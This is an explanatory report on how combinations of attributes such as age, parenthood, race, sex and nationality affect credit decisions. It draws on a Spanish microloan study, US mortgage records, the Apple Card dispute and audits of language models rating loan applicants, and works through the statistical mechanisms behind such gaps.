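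The single-parent gap was −0.061 among older borrowers, who made up 93% of single parents, and −0.121 among younger ones. Like the previous breakdown, these figures imply an overall gap of about −0.066. Single parents would still pass the test, but their gap would be as wide as the gap between divorced and married borrowers, the widest for any single attribute. It would also no longer be much smaller than the subgroup gaps, except the one for younger borrowers.

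For borrowers with three or more children, the text gives an average odds difference of −0.081, but the table gives −0.031. Both values pass the fairness test. The table is probably right, because a later passage repeats its figure and the difference among older borrowers, who made up 99% of those with three or more children, was −0.026.

The discussion also lists young single people among the disadvantaged groups, but the results don't support this. Young single people fared slightly better under the model than older single people, by 0.023, and young married people had the largest gap.

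Two smaller errors affect how to read the measures. The printed formula for the average odds difference halves only the gap in false positive rates, which would give the gap in true positive rates twice the weight. The reported results fit the usual formula, which halves both gaps, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula. According to a note to the comparison of the four models, positive changes are improvements in fairness. This is wrong for gender, because the change of 0.056 in the traditional model widened women's advantage from 0.009 to 0.065.

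Kim and colleagues also publish the averages of their 500 bootstrap samples without the spread, so readers cannot tell how much the −0.151 for young married borrowers might change in another sample. Nor can they tell whether the −0.099 for young divorced borrowers, which is just inside the limit, differs meaningfully from a failing value. The entire data set included only 115 young divorced borrowers.

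Kim and colleagues defend their smaller subgroups by noting that most have more than 1,000 members, as many as the whole German Credit data set, which many fairness studies use. The comparison is not very reassuring. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports an audit of about 31 subgroups in the German data that confirmed only 0.3 violations on average, which could mean either that treatment was fair or that there was too little data to detect violations.

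### Borrowers the lender had already accepted

The selective labels problem applies here too, because all 129,457 people in the study had received a loan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accepted borrowers are unlikely to represent all applicants.

Kreditech, a German microlender, once gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them first, so the group included people it would normally have refused. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these 1,967 customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the normal way.

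For the Spanish lender, it is unclear which way this error runs. If the lender had accepted only the most promising young parents, those in the data would be more likely to repay than young parents in general, and the true difference in repayment would be larger than 13 points. If it had been more lenient with young parents than with others, the true difference would be smaller. The true gaps in error rates could also be larger or smaller than those measured. The study therefore supports conclusions about how a new model would treat the kind of borrower this lender already accepts. It cannot establish how many young parents the lender wrongly turned away, or whether its own scoring system had the same gaps.

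### Later versions and attempts to repeat the study

The study dates from August 2023 and does not seem to have been published in a journal. A later version apparently forms part of Savina Kim's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Double-edged sword of AI & big data* (Kim, 2024). The thesis abstract describes a study of intersectionality that used repayment outcomes and a wider range of credit data. The anonymous lender's records are not among the standard public data sets, so it is hard for others to check the discrepancies or rerun the model.

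The study also seems not to have been replicated with another lender. The closest match, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. It also found only a small gender gap, with creditworthy women approved 3.5 percentage points more often than creditworthy men. But it tested each attribute separately and left combinations to future work. Some of its figures are hard to reconcile. The gaps it reports for its main disadvantaged group imply approval rates of about 12% and 17%, but a model that approved so few people could not have been right 78.5% of the time when 85% of borrowers repaid.

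In their slides for a December 2025 talk, *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged*, the original researchers still listed intersectionality as a big topic in need of research (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2025).

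## What do other lending records and tests of language models show?

Most of the evidence on combinations of attributes outside Spain comes from American mortgage records. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975, US lenders report each application, its outcome and the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) reports that these records cover about 95% of US mortgage activity. Unlike the Spanish data, the HMDA records include refused applications, but the selective labels problem remains, so mortgage studies generally do not measure true positive rates. Instead, they estimate an adjusted gap, the difference in refusal rates between groups with similar recorded finances.

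The size of an adjusted gap depends heavily on which finances the records contain. García and Garriga used the public version, which has no credit scores. After they adjusted for the recorded finances and for differences between lenders, Black applicants' refusal rate was 7.8 percentage points higher than white applicants'. Federal Reserve researchers also have a confidential version with credit scores. Using that version, *Higher mortgage denials for solo applicants feed racial disparities in lending* (Horowitz, Ky and Starling, 2023) reports a gap of 2.8 points, and *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports 1 to 2 points. The samples differ, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference. Neither version records savings, other wealth, marital status, children or citizenship.

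### Race, sex and applying alone

The clearest interaction in these records is between race and applying without a co-applicant. Horowitz and colleagues studied 30-year home purchase loans from 2018 to 2021 that met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders refused only 3.7% of these applications. The method comes from Ky and Lim (2022), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, who adjusted for credit score and for the size of the loan and the debts relative to the property's value and the applicant's income. The published gaps imply these adjusted refusal rates:

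| | Two applicants of the same race | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Black | 3.7% | 6.1% |

Applying alone is associated with a refusal rate 0.8 percentage points higher among white applicants and 2.4 points higher among Black applicants, an interaction of 1.6 points. The interaction is present whether measured in percentage points or in odds. If the odds for the two disadvantages multiplied, the refusal rate for Black applicants applying alone would be about 5%. Horowitz and colleagues give no margin of error for the interaction.

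Black applicants also apply alone more often. Of applications with a Black applicant, 31% had a co-applicant, against 48% of those with a white applicant, so a comparison by race alone partly reflects the difference between joint and single applications. This difference cannot explain the whole racial gap, because lenders refused Black pairs more often than white pairs. But Black applicants with a white co-applicant did about as well as two white applicants.

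Applying alone is only a rough proxy for being single, because a married person can apply alone and some co-applicants are parents helping a son or daughter.

Among white, Black and Latino people applying alone, men had higher adjusted refusal rates than women. Unadjusted figures can show the opposite. National Mortgage Professional's *Single Women Rejected Most Often* gives 2024 refusal rates of 15.7% for women applying alone and 12.1% for men. The two sets of figures cover different years and loan types, and the women's weaker finances could also explain much of the reversal. Missing wealth data probably don't explain the men's higher adjusted rates, since households headed by a man alone tend to have more wealth than those headed by a woman alone.

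The order of the names on a joint application may matter, so a study of sole applicants alone can miss some disparities. *Gender and ethno‐racial disparities in access to mortgage credit* (Loya, 2023) used HMDA records from 2018 and 2019 and found that women applying alone did as well as men or better in every ethnic group. But joint applications headed by a woman had worse outcomes than those headed by a man, and the difference was substantially larger for Black and Latino applicants than for white ones.

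### Couples by the sex of both partners

*New Results on the Disparities Between Same-Sex and Different-Sex Couples* (Eilam and Lee, 2025) casts some doubt on the penalty for listing the woman first. Eilam and Lee used a sample of the confidential records for 2018 and 2019. After they adjusted for both partners' credit scores, the lender, the county, the month and the individual loan officer, refusal rates did not differ significantly between couples with the woman listed first and couples with the man listed first. However, they did not repeat the comparison within each ethnic group, so a penalty for Black and Latino couples could remain.

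Eilam and Lee found a gap for male couples. Lenders refused 7.25% of couples with a man listed first and a woman second, and the adjusted refusal rate for two men was 2 percentage points higher. There was no significant gap for two women, so combining all same-sex couples would have made the men's disadvantage look smaller. Eilam and Lee inferred who was a couple from the sexes listed on the application. They left out pairs at least 25 years apart to exclude parents and children, but two brothers buying a house together would still count as a male couple.

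This is one of the few studies that separate a person's decision from a computer's. Most of the applications went first through an automated underwriting system, software that recommends approval, refusal or a manual review. Its refusal rates did not differ significantly between male couples and similar mixed couples. The gap appeared only in the loan officers' final decisions. Officers refused 6.7% of the male couples whom the software had approved, against 3.8% of the mixed couples with the man listed first. They also approved a smaller share of the male couples whom the software had rejected, 61% against 74%.

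Prejudice is one possible reason. Officers may also have had relevant information that the software lacked. Male couples who borrowed in 2018 and 2019 fell seriously behind on payments more often during the pandemic than similar mixed couples, although male couples who had borrowed earlier did not.

### Interactions that change from bank to bank

National averages can hide differences between lenders, which each have their own rules. Dietrich (2009), in *Does Multiple Jeopardy Exist in Mortgage Markets?*, looked for interactions at individual banks. Dietrich worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, and used data from three of its fair lending examinations, including credit scores and other risk factors. The table shows the interactions in refusal rates, in percentage points. A positive figure means more refusals than the separate effects predict.

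| | Examination 1 | Examination 2 | Examination 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and female | −0.6 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Hispanic and female | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Asian and female | −1.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Only the −1.7 is statistically significant, and it favours the applicants. The results for interest rates varied more. Applications classed as both Hispanic and female carried rates 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) below what the separate effects of ethnicity and sex predict in the first examination, and 9 above in the second.

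These results are weaker evidence about women than the labels suggest. Dietrich classed an application as female if either applicant was a woman, so the female group included most couples as well as women applying alone. Any advantage of having a co-applicant therefore looks like an advantage of being female. Given the later findings on applying alone, this grouping could easily hide a disadvantage for Black women without a partner.

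Dietrich also examined 2005 HMDA records from the 22 largest national banks, requiring at least 50 approvals and 50 refusals in every group. Only 11 banks had enough applications to estimate the interaction between being Black and being female.

Dietrich also summarises a 2002 study by Robinson, one of the few to consider whether applicants had children, which used data from an earlier Boston study. White couples with children had higher refusal rates if the woman had a job or was looking for one than if she stayed at home. The pattern was the opposite among Black and Hispanic couples.

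### Older men who refinance

Age and sex interact too, though in mortgages the disadvantage falls on older applicants. *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* (Amornsiripanitch, 2023) analysed about 5 million refinancing applications made from 2018 to 2020 by people without a co-borrower. It controlled for factors including credit score, income, property type, neighbourhood and whether automated underwriting software had approved the loan. Refusal rates were 2.4 percentage points higher for applicants in their fifties than for those aged 18 to 24, 3.5 points higher for those in their sixties and 5.5 points higher for those aged 70 or over. The average refusal rate was 17.5%.

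Women's refusal rates also rose with age, but more slowly than men's. The gap became statistically clear at about 50 and kept widening. But among loans sold to Fannie Mae, women paid slightly higher interest rates than men after adjustment.

The study does not contradict the Spanish finding about young parents. Its applicants already had a mortgage, so those under 25 were an unusual and probably creditworthy group, and HMDA data do not show which applicants have children.

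### The Apple Card dispute

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, a new card issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and he said her credit score was higher than his. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

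New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York State and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar outcomes. The department explained that spouses who share their money can still have different credit records, for instance if one is only an authorised user of the other's card. It also criticised the companies' customer service and lack of transparency.

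Comparing women with men does not settle a complaint about married women. If the model had favoured single women and penalised wives, the two effects could have offset each other. US rules generally bar card issuers from asking about an applicant's sex or, for an individual card in a state such as New York, marital status. The bank would therefore have had no direct record for comparing wives with husbands or with single women.

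The controls limit the comparison to people with similar credit records. If marriage leaves more women than men with a short record in their own name, the comparison leaves out that disadvantage. The finding is therefore good evidence that the model did not treat similar applicants differently by sex, but weak evidence about whether marriage affected women's access to credit.

### Nationality and class

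Studies that examine nationality together with gender or income are very rare. HMDA data include ethnicity, but a Mexican citizen and an American with Mexican grandparents can be listed the same way. García and Garriga found that recorded characteristics explain only 2.7% of the gap in refusals between Hispanic and white applicants. Immigration status or a short American credit record might explain part of the rest, but researchers cannot separate these from unequal treatment using the public data. In a Finnish case, a lender refused an applicant after scoring him partly on his native language and sex, but the case gives no rates for groups.

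Researchers have plenty of data on income but seldom treat it as a sensitive attribute. In 2024, the median income of applicants refused a mortgage for a main home was $71,000, compared with $104,000 for all applicants. Most studies hold income constant to isolate race or sex. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means they cannot show whether, for example, low income reduces a Black applicant's chance of approval more than a white applicant's. García and Garriga also report higher refusal rates in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and in those with larger minority populations, though these neighbourhood patterns may not hold for individual applicants.

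### Language models asked to judge loan applications

In experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can vary any attribute of an applicant. They write two applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's race and compare the model's answers. These experiments measure how a model responds to a prompt, not how any lender treats its customers.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential experiment, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real mortgage applications from HMDA data, assigned each a race and a credit score, and asked their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The model recommended denying Black applicants more often than white applicants. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher to be approved at the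 same rate. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave similar results. The disparities also appeared when race was signalled only by a name or a city.

The racial gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the harm may therefore be intersectional, although it combines race with a measure of credit risk rather than a second sensitive attribute. Approval gaps can't be as large where a model approves almost everyone, but this does not fully explain the pattern, because the gap in recommended interest rates also widened, from 35 to 47 basis points. Gender made no clear difference on average, and the published comparisons do not examine gender and race together.

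Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the average interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. This is encouraging, but the result covers only race.

Later audits of single attributes disagree about which groups the models favour:

- *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used simulated mortgage applicants and found that the size of the racial gap depended on the model and the prompt. With a simple prompt, the model Command R offered Black applicants lower interest rates than white ones.
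- In *MASCA* (2025), a test of a credit assessment system made up of several language models, changing the applicant from male to female altered 14 of 115 decisions. With so few cases, ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the changes.
- *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences on loan decisions that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Five models favoured women, and two favoured ethnic minorities. Three reacted to the applicant's language proficiency, which could matter for immigrants.

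*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the fullest test of how language models rate credit applicants with different combinations of traits. Chupilkin prompted 18 models to act as a credit evaluator at a bank and rate a request for a three-year, $10,000 loan from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). Every applicant earned $50,000, had a credit score of 680 and had missed no payments in five years. The 32 profiles differed only in gender, race, age, citizenship and education. Each model rated every profile ten times, and the average rating was 77.3.

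| Change in the applicant | Effect on the credit rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| Black instead of white | +0.94 | 0.31 to 1.58 |
| Degree instead of none | +1.54 | 0.66 to 2.42 |
| Old instead of young | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.10 |
| Non-Western instead of Western citizen | −0.61 | −1.27 to 0.06 |

White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight groups defined by gender, race and education, at 75.87, and Black women with degrees had the highest, 2.94 points above that. White men without degrees ranked last or second to last in 16 of the 18 models.

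Their low position is almost entirely the sum of the separate effects of gender, race and education. Subtracting half of each effect from the overall average gives 75.79, almost exactly the actual figure. Testing each attribute separately would therefore have revealed each part of the disadvantage. There could still be interactions in the other subgroups, or between citizenship and gender. The study tested every combination of those two attributes, but Chupilkin reports the effect of citizenship only as an average over all the other attributes.

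It is also hard to say what a difference of 3 points on a scale of 100 would mean for a real applicant. It would change a decision only for someone close to the lender's cut-off, and Chupilkin did not set one.

Chupilkin's models favoured Black applicants on average, while those of Bowen and colleagues favoured white ones. The reversal could be due to any of three differences: newer models, a different loan, or a rating instead of a decision. Even within Chupilkin's study, one model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated Black applicants lower. A lender would therefore have to test its own model with its own prompt. Chupilkin did not test an instruction to avoid bias, so it remains unclear whether one would reduce a gap that affects only a particular combination of characteristics.

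General bias tests cannot replace credit tests. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about people described by race and gender or by race and social class. When the questions contained enough information to identify the right person, the models were more accurate on race and class if the right answer matched a stereotype. But on race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if it contradicted one. None of the questions involved judging a credit application.

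### Well-measured and barely measured combinations

The best-measured pairs are race with sex and race with applying without a co-applicant, because the number of US mortgage applications is so large. Age with sex is also well measured among homeowners who refinance. All of this evidence comes from US mortgages. Applicants for small consumer loans are often younger and poorer, and lenders may judge them on very different data.

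The mortgage studies measure marital status only indirectly, through joint applications. Almost all the evidence on parenthood combined with age comes from the Spanish loans, and Robinson's data on couples add a little on parenthood combined with race. The evidence on nationality and class is weaker still, because the main test that combines them with other attributes used fictional applicants and language models.

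Combinations of three attributes are even rarer. Dietrich considered estimating combinations of race, ethnicity and sex but found that the groups were too small, even at the largest American banks.

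## How do separate disadvantages combine inside a credit model?

The Spanish model did not use age, marital status or number of children, yet it treated young parents and young married people less favourably than comparable borrowers. At least five mechanisms can produce such a pattern: inputs that together act as a proxy for these characteristics, thin credit files, the mathematical form of the model, missing outcomes for refused applicants, and life events that change what lenders record. These mechanisms can operate at the same time, and none requires anyone at the lender to intend the result.

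### Inputs that reveal a combination only together

Suppose that 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are young single parents. The lender does not ask about age or family, but it knows whether an applicant's bank account is less than five years old, whether they pay a nursery, and whether they pay the whole rent alone. Each of these is true of 80% of young single parents and 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that the three facts are unrelated to one another within each group.

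| Facts that apply | Young single parents | Other applicants | Share who are young single parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Any one | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| Any two | 128 | 392 | 25% |
| All three | 102 | 78 | 57% |

None of the three facts alone is strong evidence that someone is a young single parent. For example, 92% of people with a new account are not. But a decision tree that splits on all three facts creates a branch in which most people are young single parents. If people in that branch often defaulted in the past, the model will give everyone in it a low score.

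Hurlin and colleagues found signs that inputs in the German Credit data, which cover loans to 310 women and 690 men, together act as a proxy for gender. No single input was strongly related to both gender and default, so checking inputs one at a time would have revealed no obvious proxy. Yet a neural network that did not use gender as an input still approved women and men at different rates, with a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in 100.

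A decision tree with slightly altered settings also failed. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had a telephone, which is only weakly related to gender or default. When the researchers gave every applicant the same value for that input, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their explanation is that inputs such as income, sector and employment history can together reveal gender, so holding one of them constant can make the combination less revealing.

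This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hurlin and colleagues fitted and tested these models on the same 1,000 loans. They also tried 891 different settings for the tree and found 33 reasonably accurate trees that failed the test of equal approval rates. At the 5% significance level they used, about 45 of 891 fair models would fail by chance, although trees built from the same data are not independent trials. Their results for Taiwanese credit card clients are more convincing, because they tested the models on 8,575 clients whose data they had not used to fit them. Only XGBoost and the neural network, both highly flexible models, failed the same test on this second data set.

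In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict clients' gender from the other fields in the Taiwanese data. The best model reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. According to the results section, the models did better when they could use age and marital status, although the abstract attributes the result to "purely non-sensitive and financial features". Predictions from financial data alone are therefore probably less accurate. The models in the British study described earlier did much better, but they had richer data.

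A credit model may not use gender even when gender can be guessed from the data. Navya and colleagues built credit models that had nearly equal approval and error rates for women and men, which they interpret as hidden bias that standard tests miss. A more cautious reading is that the models had some means of distinguishing women from men but produced little difference in outcomes. The study tried to recover only gender and did not test combinations of characteristics, so it doesn't rule out that some subgroup of women did badly.

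Newer kinds of data offer more possible proxies. The Center for Financial Inclusion, which studies access to financial services, gives phone type and installed apps as examples. It also warns that gender, ethnicity and religion interact with income, assets and use of technology in the data people leave behind, but it provides no measurements.

### Thin files and noisy scores

A credit score is noisy if it often differs widely from the applicant's true creditworthiness. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model a lender that knows how noisy each score is and takes this into account. With a single score and normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors, their formula becomes:

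estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group, and N is the variance of the score's error. A noisier score gets a smaller weight w, so the lender relies more on the group average. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's race or nationality, because it can see how thin a file is.

Suppose true creditworthiness has a mean of 600 points and a standard deviation of 50 in each of two groups, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 640. The score's error has a standard deviation of 25 points in one group and 50 in the other.

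| | Precise score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the applicant's own score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimate for an applicant who scores 660 | 648 | 630 |
| Lowest score that leads to approval | 650 | 680 |
| Chance of refusal if true creditworthiness is 670 | 21% | 58% |

Good payers with noisy scores are more likely to be scored far too low, and the lender gives less weight to even a high score. Even if the lender ignored the noise and approved every score of 640 or more, it would refuse 27% of good payers in the noisy group, compared with 12% in the precise group.

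Discounting noisy scores can also help a group. If the cut-off were 560, below the average of 600, the lender would pull low scores up towards the average and approve more of the noisy group, including more people who should have been refused. Noise therefore harms creditworthy people most when lenders are strict.

Blattner and Nelson measured the noise in a widely used American credit score, VantageScore 3.0, using the credit bureau TransUnion's records on 50 million consumers. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses and used the bureau's estimates of income, so they will have misclassified some people.

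A better model would not have closed these gaps. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in the data barely changed the gaps.

Differences in credit files explained about half of each gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The AUC was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default, compared with 0.82 for those with no default. The other half was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable. Blattner and Nelson also suspected that some borrowers had defaulted on payday loans that the main credit bureaus do not record, but adding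 data on these loans did not narrow the gap.

In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the increase in approvals came from lenders no longer refusing people who would have been worth lending to. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that risk is normally distributed. The main comparisons treat minority status and low income separately, so they do not show whether scores are even less precise for low-income minority applicants.

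Youth and immigration can each shorten a credit record, because people usually cannot borrow before 18 and lenders often cannot see records from another country. Among people who have always lived in the country, a 45-year-old can have a 27-year record and a 24-year-old a six-year record. If both had arrived two years ago, each could have a record of only two years.

The young immigrant's record is therefore no shorter than the older immigrant's, but it is harder to lengthen. If the lender could obtain foreign records, the older immigrant could have 27 years of history and the younger one still only six. Credit studies seldom record when applicants arrived, so it is unclear how much this affects approvals.

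### Scorecards that add points and models that find interactions

A traditional scorecard only adds up fixed points for each characteristic, so it deducts the same number for a short credit record whether or not the applicant has children. A flexible model such as XGBoost can make the deduction larger for parents. Which model treats a subgroup better depends on whether its members repay more or less often than their separate characteristics suggest.

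This example uses the 10,000 applicants from the earlier illustration of young parents. Suppose the permitted inputs are enough to identify exactly who is young and who has children. The lender again earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default, so its cut-off is an 80% chance of repayment.

| | Applicants | Repayment rate, case 1 | Repayment rate, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, no children | 5,000 | 90% | 90% |
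| 25 or over, with children | 4,000 | 88% | 85% |
| Under 25, no children | 900 | 87% | 82% |
| Under 25, with children | 100 | 70% | 88% |
| *Scorecard's prediction for under 25 with children* | | *82%* | *77%* |

The predictions in the last row come from a logistic regression with one weight for youth and one for parenthood. Young parents are only 1% of applicants, so the other 9,900 largely determine both weights.

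In case 1, young parents repay much less often than their separate characteristics imply. The scorecard predicts that 82% will repay, so the lender approves all 100 and loses €5,000 in total. A flexible model correctly predicts 70%, so the lender refuses all 100, including the 70 who would have repaid.

In case 2, young parents repay more often than their characteristics imply. The scorecard predicts that 77% will repay, so the lender refuses all 100. If it had approved them, 88 would have repaid and it would have made a profit of €4,000. The lender would approve them if it used the flexible model.

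Neither change shows up in the average prediction for young applicants. In case 1, switching to the flexible model lowers the prediction for young parents by 12 percentage points and raises it for young people without children by just over 1 point. There are nine times as many young people without children as young parents, so the average for everyone under 25 stays at 85.3%. An auditor who compared average scores by age before and after the switch would find no difference.

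The Spanish loans resemble case 1, so an additive scorecard would probably have been more lenient towards young parents than XGBoost was, but Kim and colleagues did not compare the two.

A scorecard can represent an interaction between characteristics if a single input combines them. The German Credit data, for example, store sex and marital status in one field, so a scorecard can give single men their own number of points. As Hurlin and colleagues note, the same field puts married and divorced women in one category, so a model cannot use it to tell them apart and an auditor cannot use it to check whether they fare differently.

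*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to compare default predictions from traditional and machine learning models. It considers two ways in which the newer models could change who benefits. One is flexibility, the ability to find more complicated relationships between the inputs and default. The other is triangulation, working out an excluded characteristic such as race from the other inputs.

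Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from the newer models. When Fuster and colleagues simulated a credit market, differences in interest rates grew both between racial groups and within them, mainly because the newer models could fit more complex relationships in the data, not because they inferred race from other variables. Removing proxies for race would therefore have left most of the change in place. The wider differences within groups would be expected if flexible models separate people whom a simpler model treats alike, but the comparison by race does not show which subgroups lost.

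These results are compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group hardly improved accuracy, which suggests that the same credit history predicts default in much the same way whoever the borrower is. Suppose that, for everyone, combining a low income with a large loan adds more risk than the two do separately. A flexible model will raise its estimate of risk for people with both, and a group whose members more often have both will lose from the change.

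### Refused applicants whose outcomes stay unknown

Lenders update their models as borrowers repay or default, which should correct mistakes over time, but they cannot learn this way about people they refuse.

Suppose a lender requires an 80% repayment rate and has made 20 loans to members of a small subgroup, 85% of whom would repay. There is a 17% chance that fewer than 16 of the 20 repay. If that happens and the lender relies on this record alone, it stops lending to the subgroup and gets no further evidence to correct its error. If instead only 75% of the subgroup would repay but 17 of the first 20 do, the lender keeps lending and eventually discovers its error from later defaults.

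Overly harsh errors can therefore persist, even though overly generous ones tend to disappear. Small subgroups are the most exposed because their repayment rates vary more by chance. In the first example, a repayment rate below 80% would be extremely unlikely with 2,000 loans instead of 20. Models usually combine a subgroup's own record with data on similar applicants, which can reduce the problem or, as with the additive scorecard, cause it.

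Missing outcomes also affect the two cases in the previous example differently. In case 1, the scorecard leads the lender to approve young parents, and their defaults enter its records. In case 2, the lender refuses them and never finds out that 88% would have repaid. If the lender later trains a flexible model on its own past loans, the model can learn the interaction that counts against young parents but not the one in their favour. More flexible models may therefore learn more penalties than bonuses for subgroups that lenders rarely approved. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and the mortgage and microloan studies do not test it.

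Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data had other credit. To judge how risky refused applicants were, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This method leaves out people with no other credit, who have the thinnest files.

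Their second method used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages US banks to serve their whole local community. Banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. The additional borrowers would otherwise have narrowly missed approval, so their repayment shows the risk of lending to applicants near the cut-off. Their repayment shows less about subgroups far below the cut-off.

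An applicant who is refused a loan cannot build a record of repaying it, so their file stays thin and their next score is noisy too. Blattner and Nelson suggest the term "credit score hysteresis" for this persistence, borrowing a word economists use for unemployment that becomes permanent. They present it as a likely consequence of their findings and do not measure how long it lasts.

### How marriage, migration, work and class enter the data

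Some disadvantages begin before the lender builds a model, because family, migration and work determine what a person's credit record can contain. The table shows the main ways this happens. Most of it is inference from how credit records work, since few studies trace the effects of these events on loan decisions.

| Circumstance | Effect on the data | Attributes it touches | Where they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
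| Credit held in a spouse's name | Short or empty record of one's own | Marital status, gender | Divorced and widowed women |
| Move from another country | Record starts on arrival | Nationality, age | Young immigrants |
| Career break | Lower income, shorter time in job | Parental status, gender | Single mothers |
| Low income | Fewer accounts, more past defaults | Class | Low-income single parents, young people without family savings |
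| Poor neighbourhood | Lower average repayment in the postcode | Class, nationality, race | Recent immigrants with low incomes |

A woman might move abroad at 30 to marry, and her husband might then hold all the couple's credit in his own name. If she had only moved, by 38 she could have eight years of credit history in her new country. If she had only married, she could have the 12 years from before the wedding. Because she did both, she has no history there from her 20 years as an adult. The lost years add up, but the consequences don't, because a lender can usually score a record of eight years and cannot score an empty one. She might not notice the problem until a divorce, when she first applies alone.

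A career break lowers recent income and resets the time spent in the current job, both of which lenders commonly use as inputs. A partner's earnings can keep the household's payments up to date during the break. A single parent has no such protection, so the same break is more likely to leave missed payments on their record as well.

Disadvantages can also interact within a single input, such as household income per person. Suppose every adult earns €1,800 a month. A single person and a couple without children both have €1,800 per person. With one child, the couple has €1,200 per person and the single parent has €900. Being single therefore lowers income per person by €300, but only when there is a child. A scorecard that uses this input will reflect the interaction even if it only adds points.

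The Spanish lender recorded income per person, which might help explain why having one or two children counted against its single borrowers but not its married ones. It is unclear, though, whether income per person was among the 376 variables that Kim and colleagues kept.

American credit scores generally leave out income, which lenders assess separately, but the data behind them can still reflect social class. Low-income applicants have fewer accounts, more past defaults and fewer mortgages on their files, and Blattner and Nelson found that scores are less accurate for people with each of these features.

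A postcode affects an applicant's score most when the applicant has little credit history. Suppose the lender uses the neighbourhood's average as the group average in the formula for noisy scores. If that average is 50 points lower than elsewhere, an applicant with a precise score loses 10 points and one with a noisy score loses 25. A young immigrant with a thin file would therefore lose more points for living in a poor neighbourhood than a long-established resident next door.

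## Is a subgroup treated unfairly if it does repay less often?

If young parents default more often than other borrowers, a lender that refuses more of them may simply be predicting accurately. In the Spanish data, 52% of under-25s with one or two children repaid, compared with 65% of those without children. A lender that approved both groups equally often would probably have to accept worse risks in one than in the other. Differences in repayment also affect error rates, so this objection may apply to separation too, the criterion that Kim and colleagues chose, even though it compares only people with the same outcome.

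### Why the criteria conflict

If p is a group's repayment rate, a share p × TPR of its applicants get a loan and repay it, and a share (1 − p) × FPR get a loan and default. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two. Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision but different repayment rates, they cannot have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless the model approves no one who would default. The table applies the formula to 1,000 applicants from each of two groups:

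| | 65% repay | 52% repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 520 of 650 | 416 of 520 |
| Approved and default | 130 of 350 | 104 of 480 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 22% |

Creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups, but the average odds difference is about −0.08 because the model refuses a larger share of the people who would default in the disadvantaged group. These round figures are illustrative, not new estimates for the Spanish study. Kim and colleagues concluded that the model in that study also refused a larger share of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged groups.

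The lender could equalise the error rates by approving 37% of likely defaulters in the second group as well. But 30% of that group's approved borrowers would then default, compared with 20% in the first.

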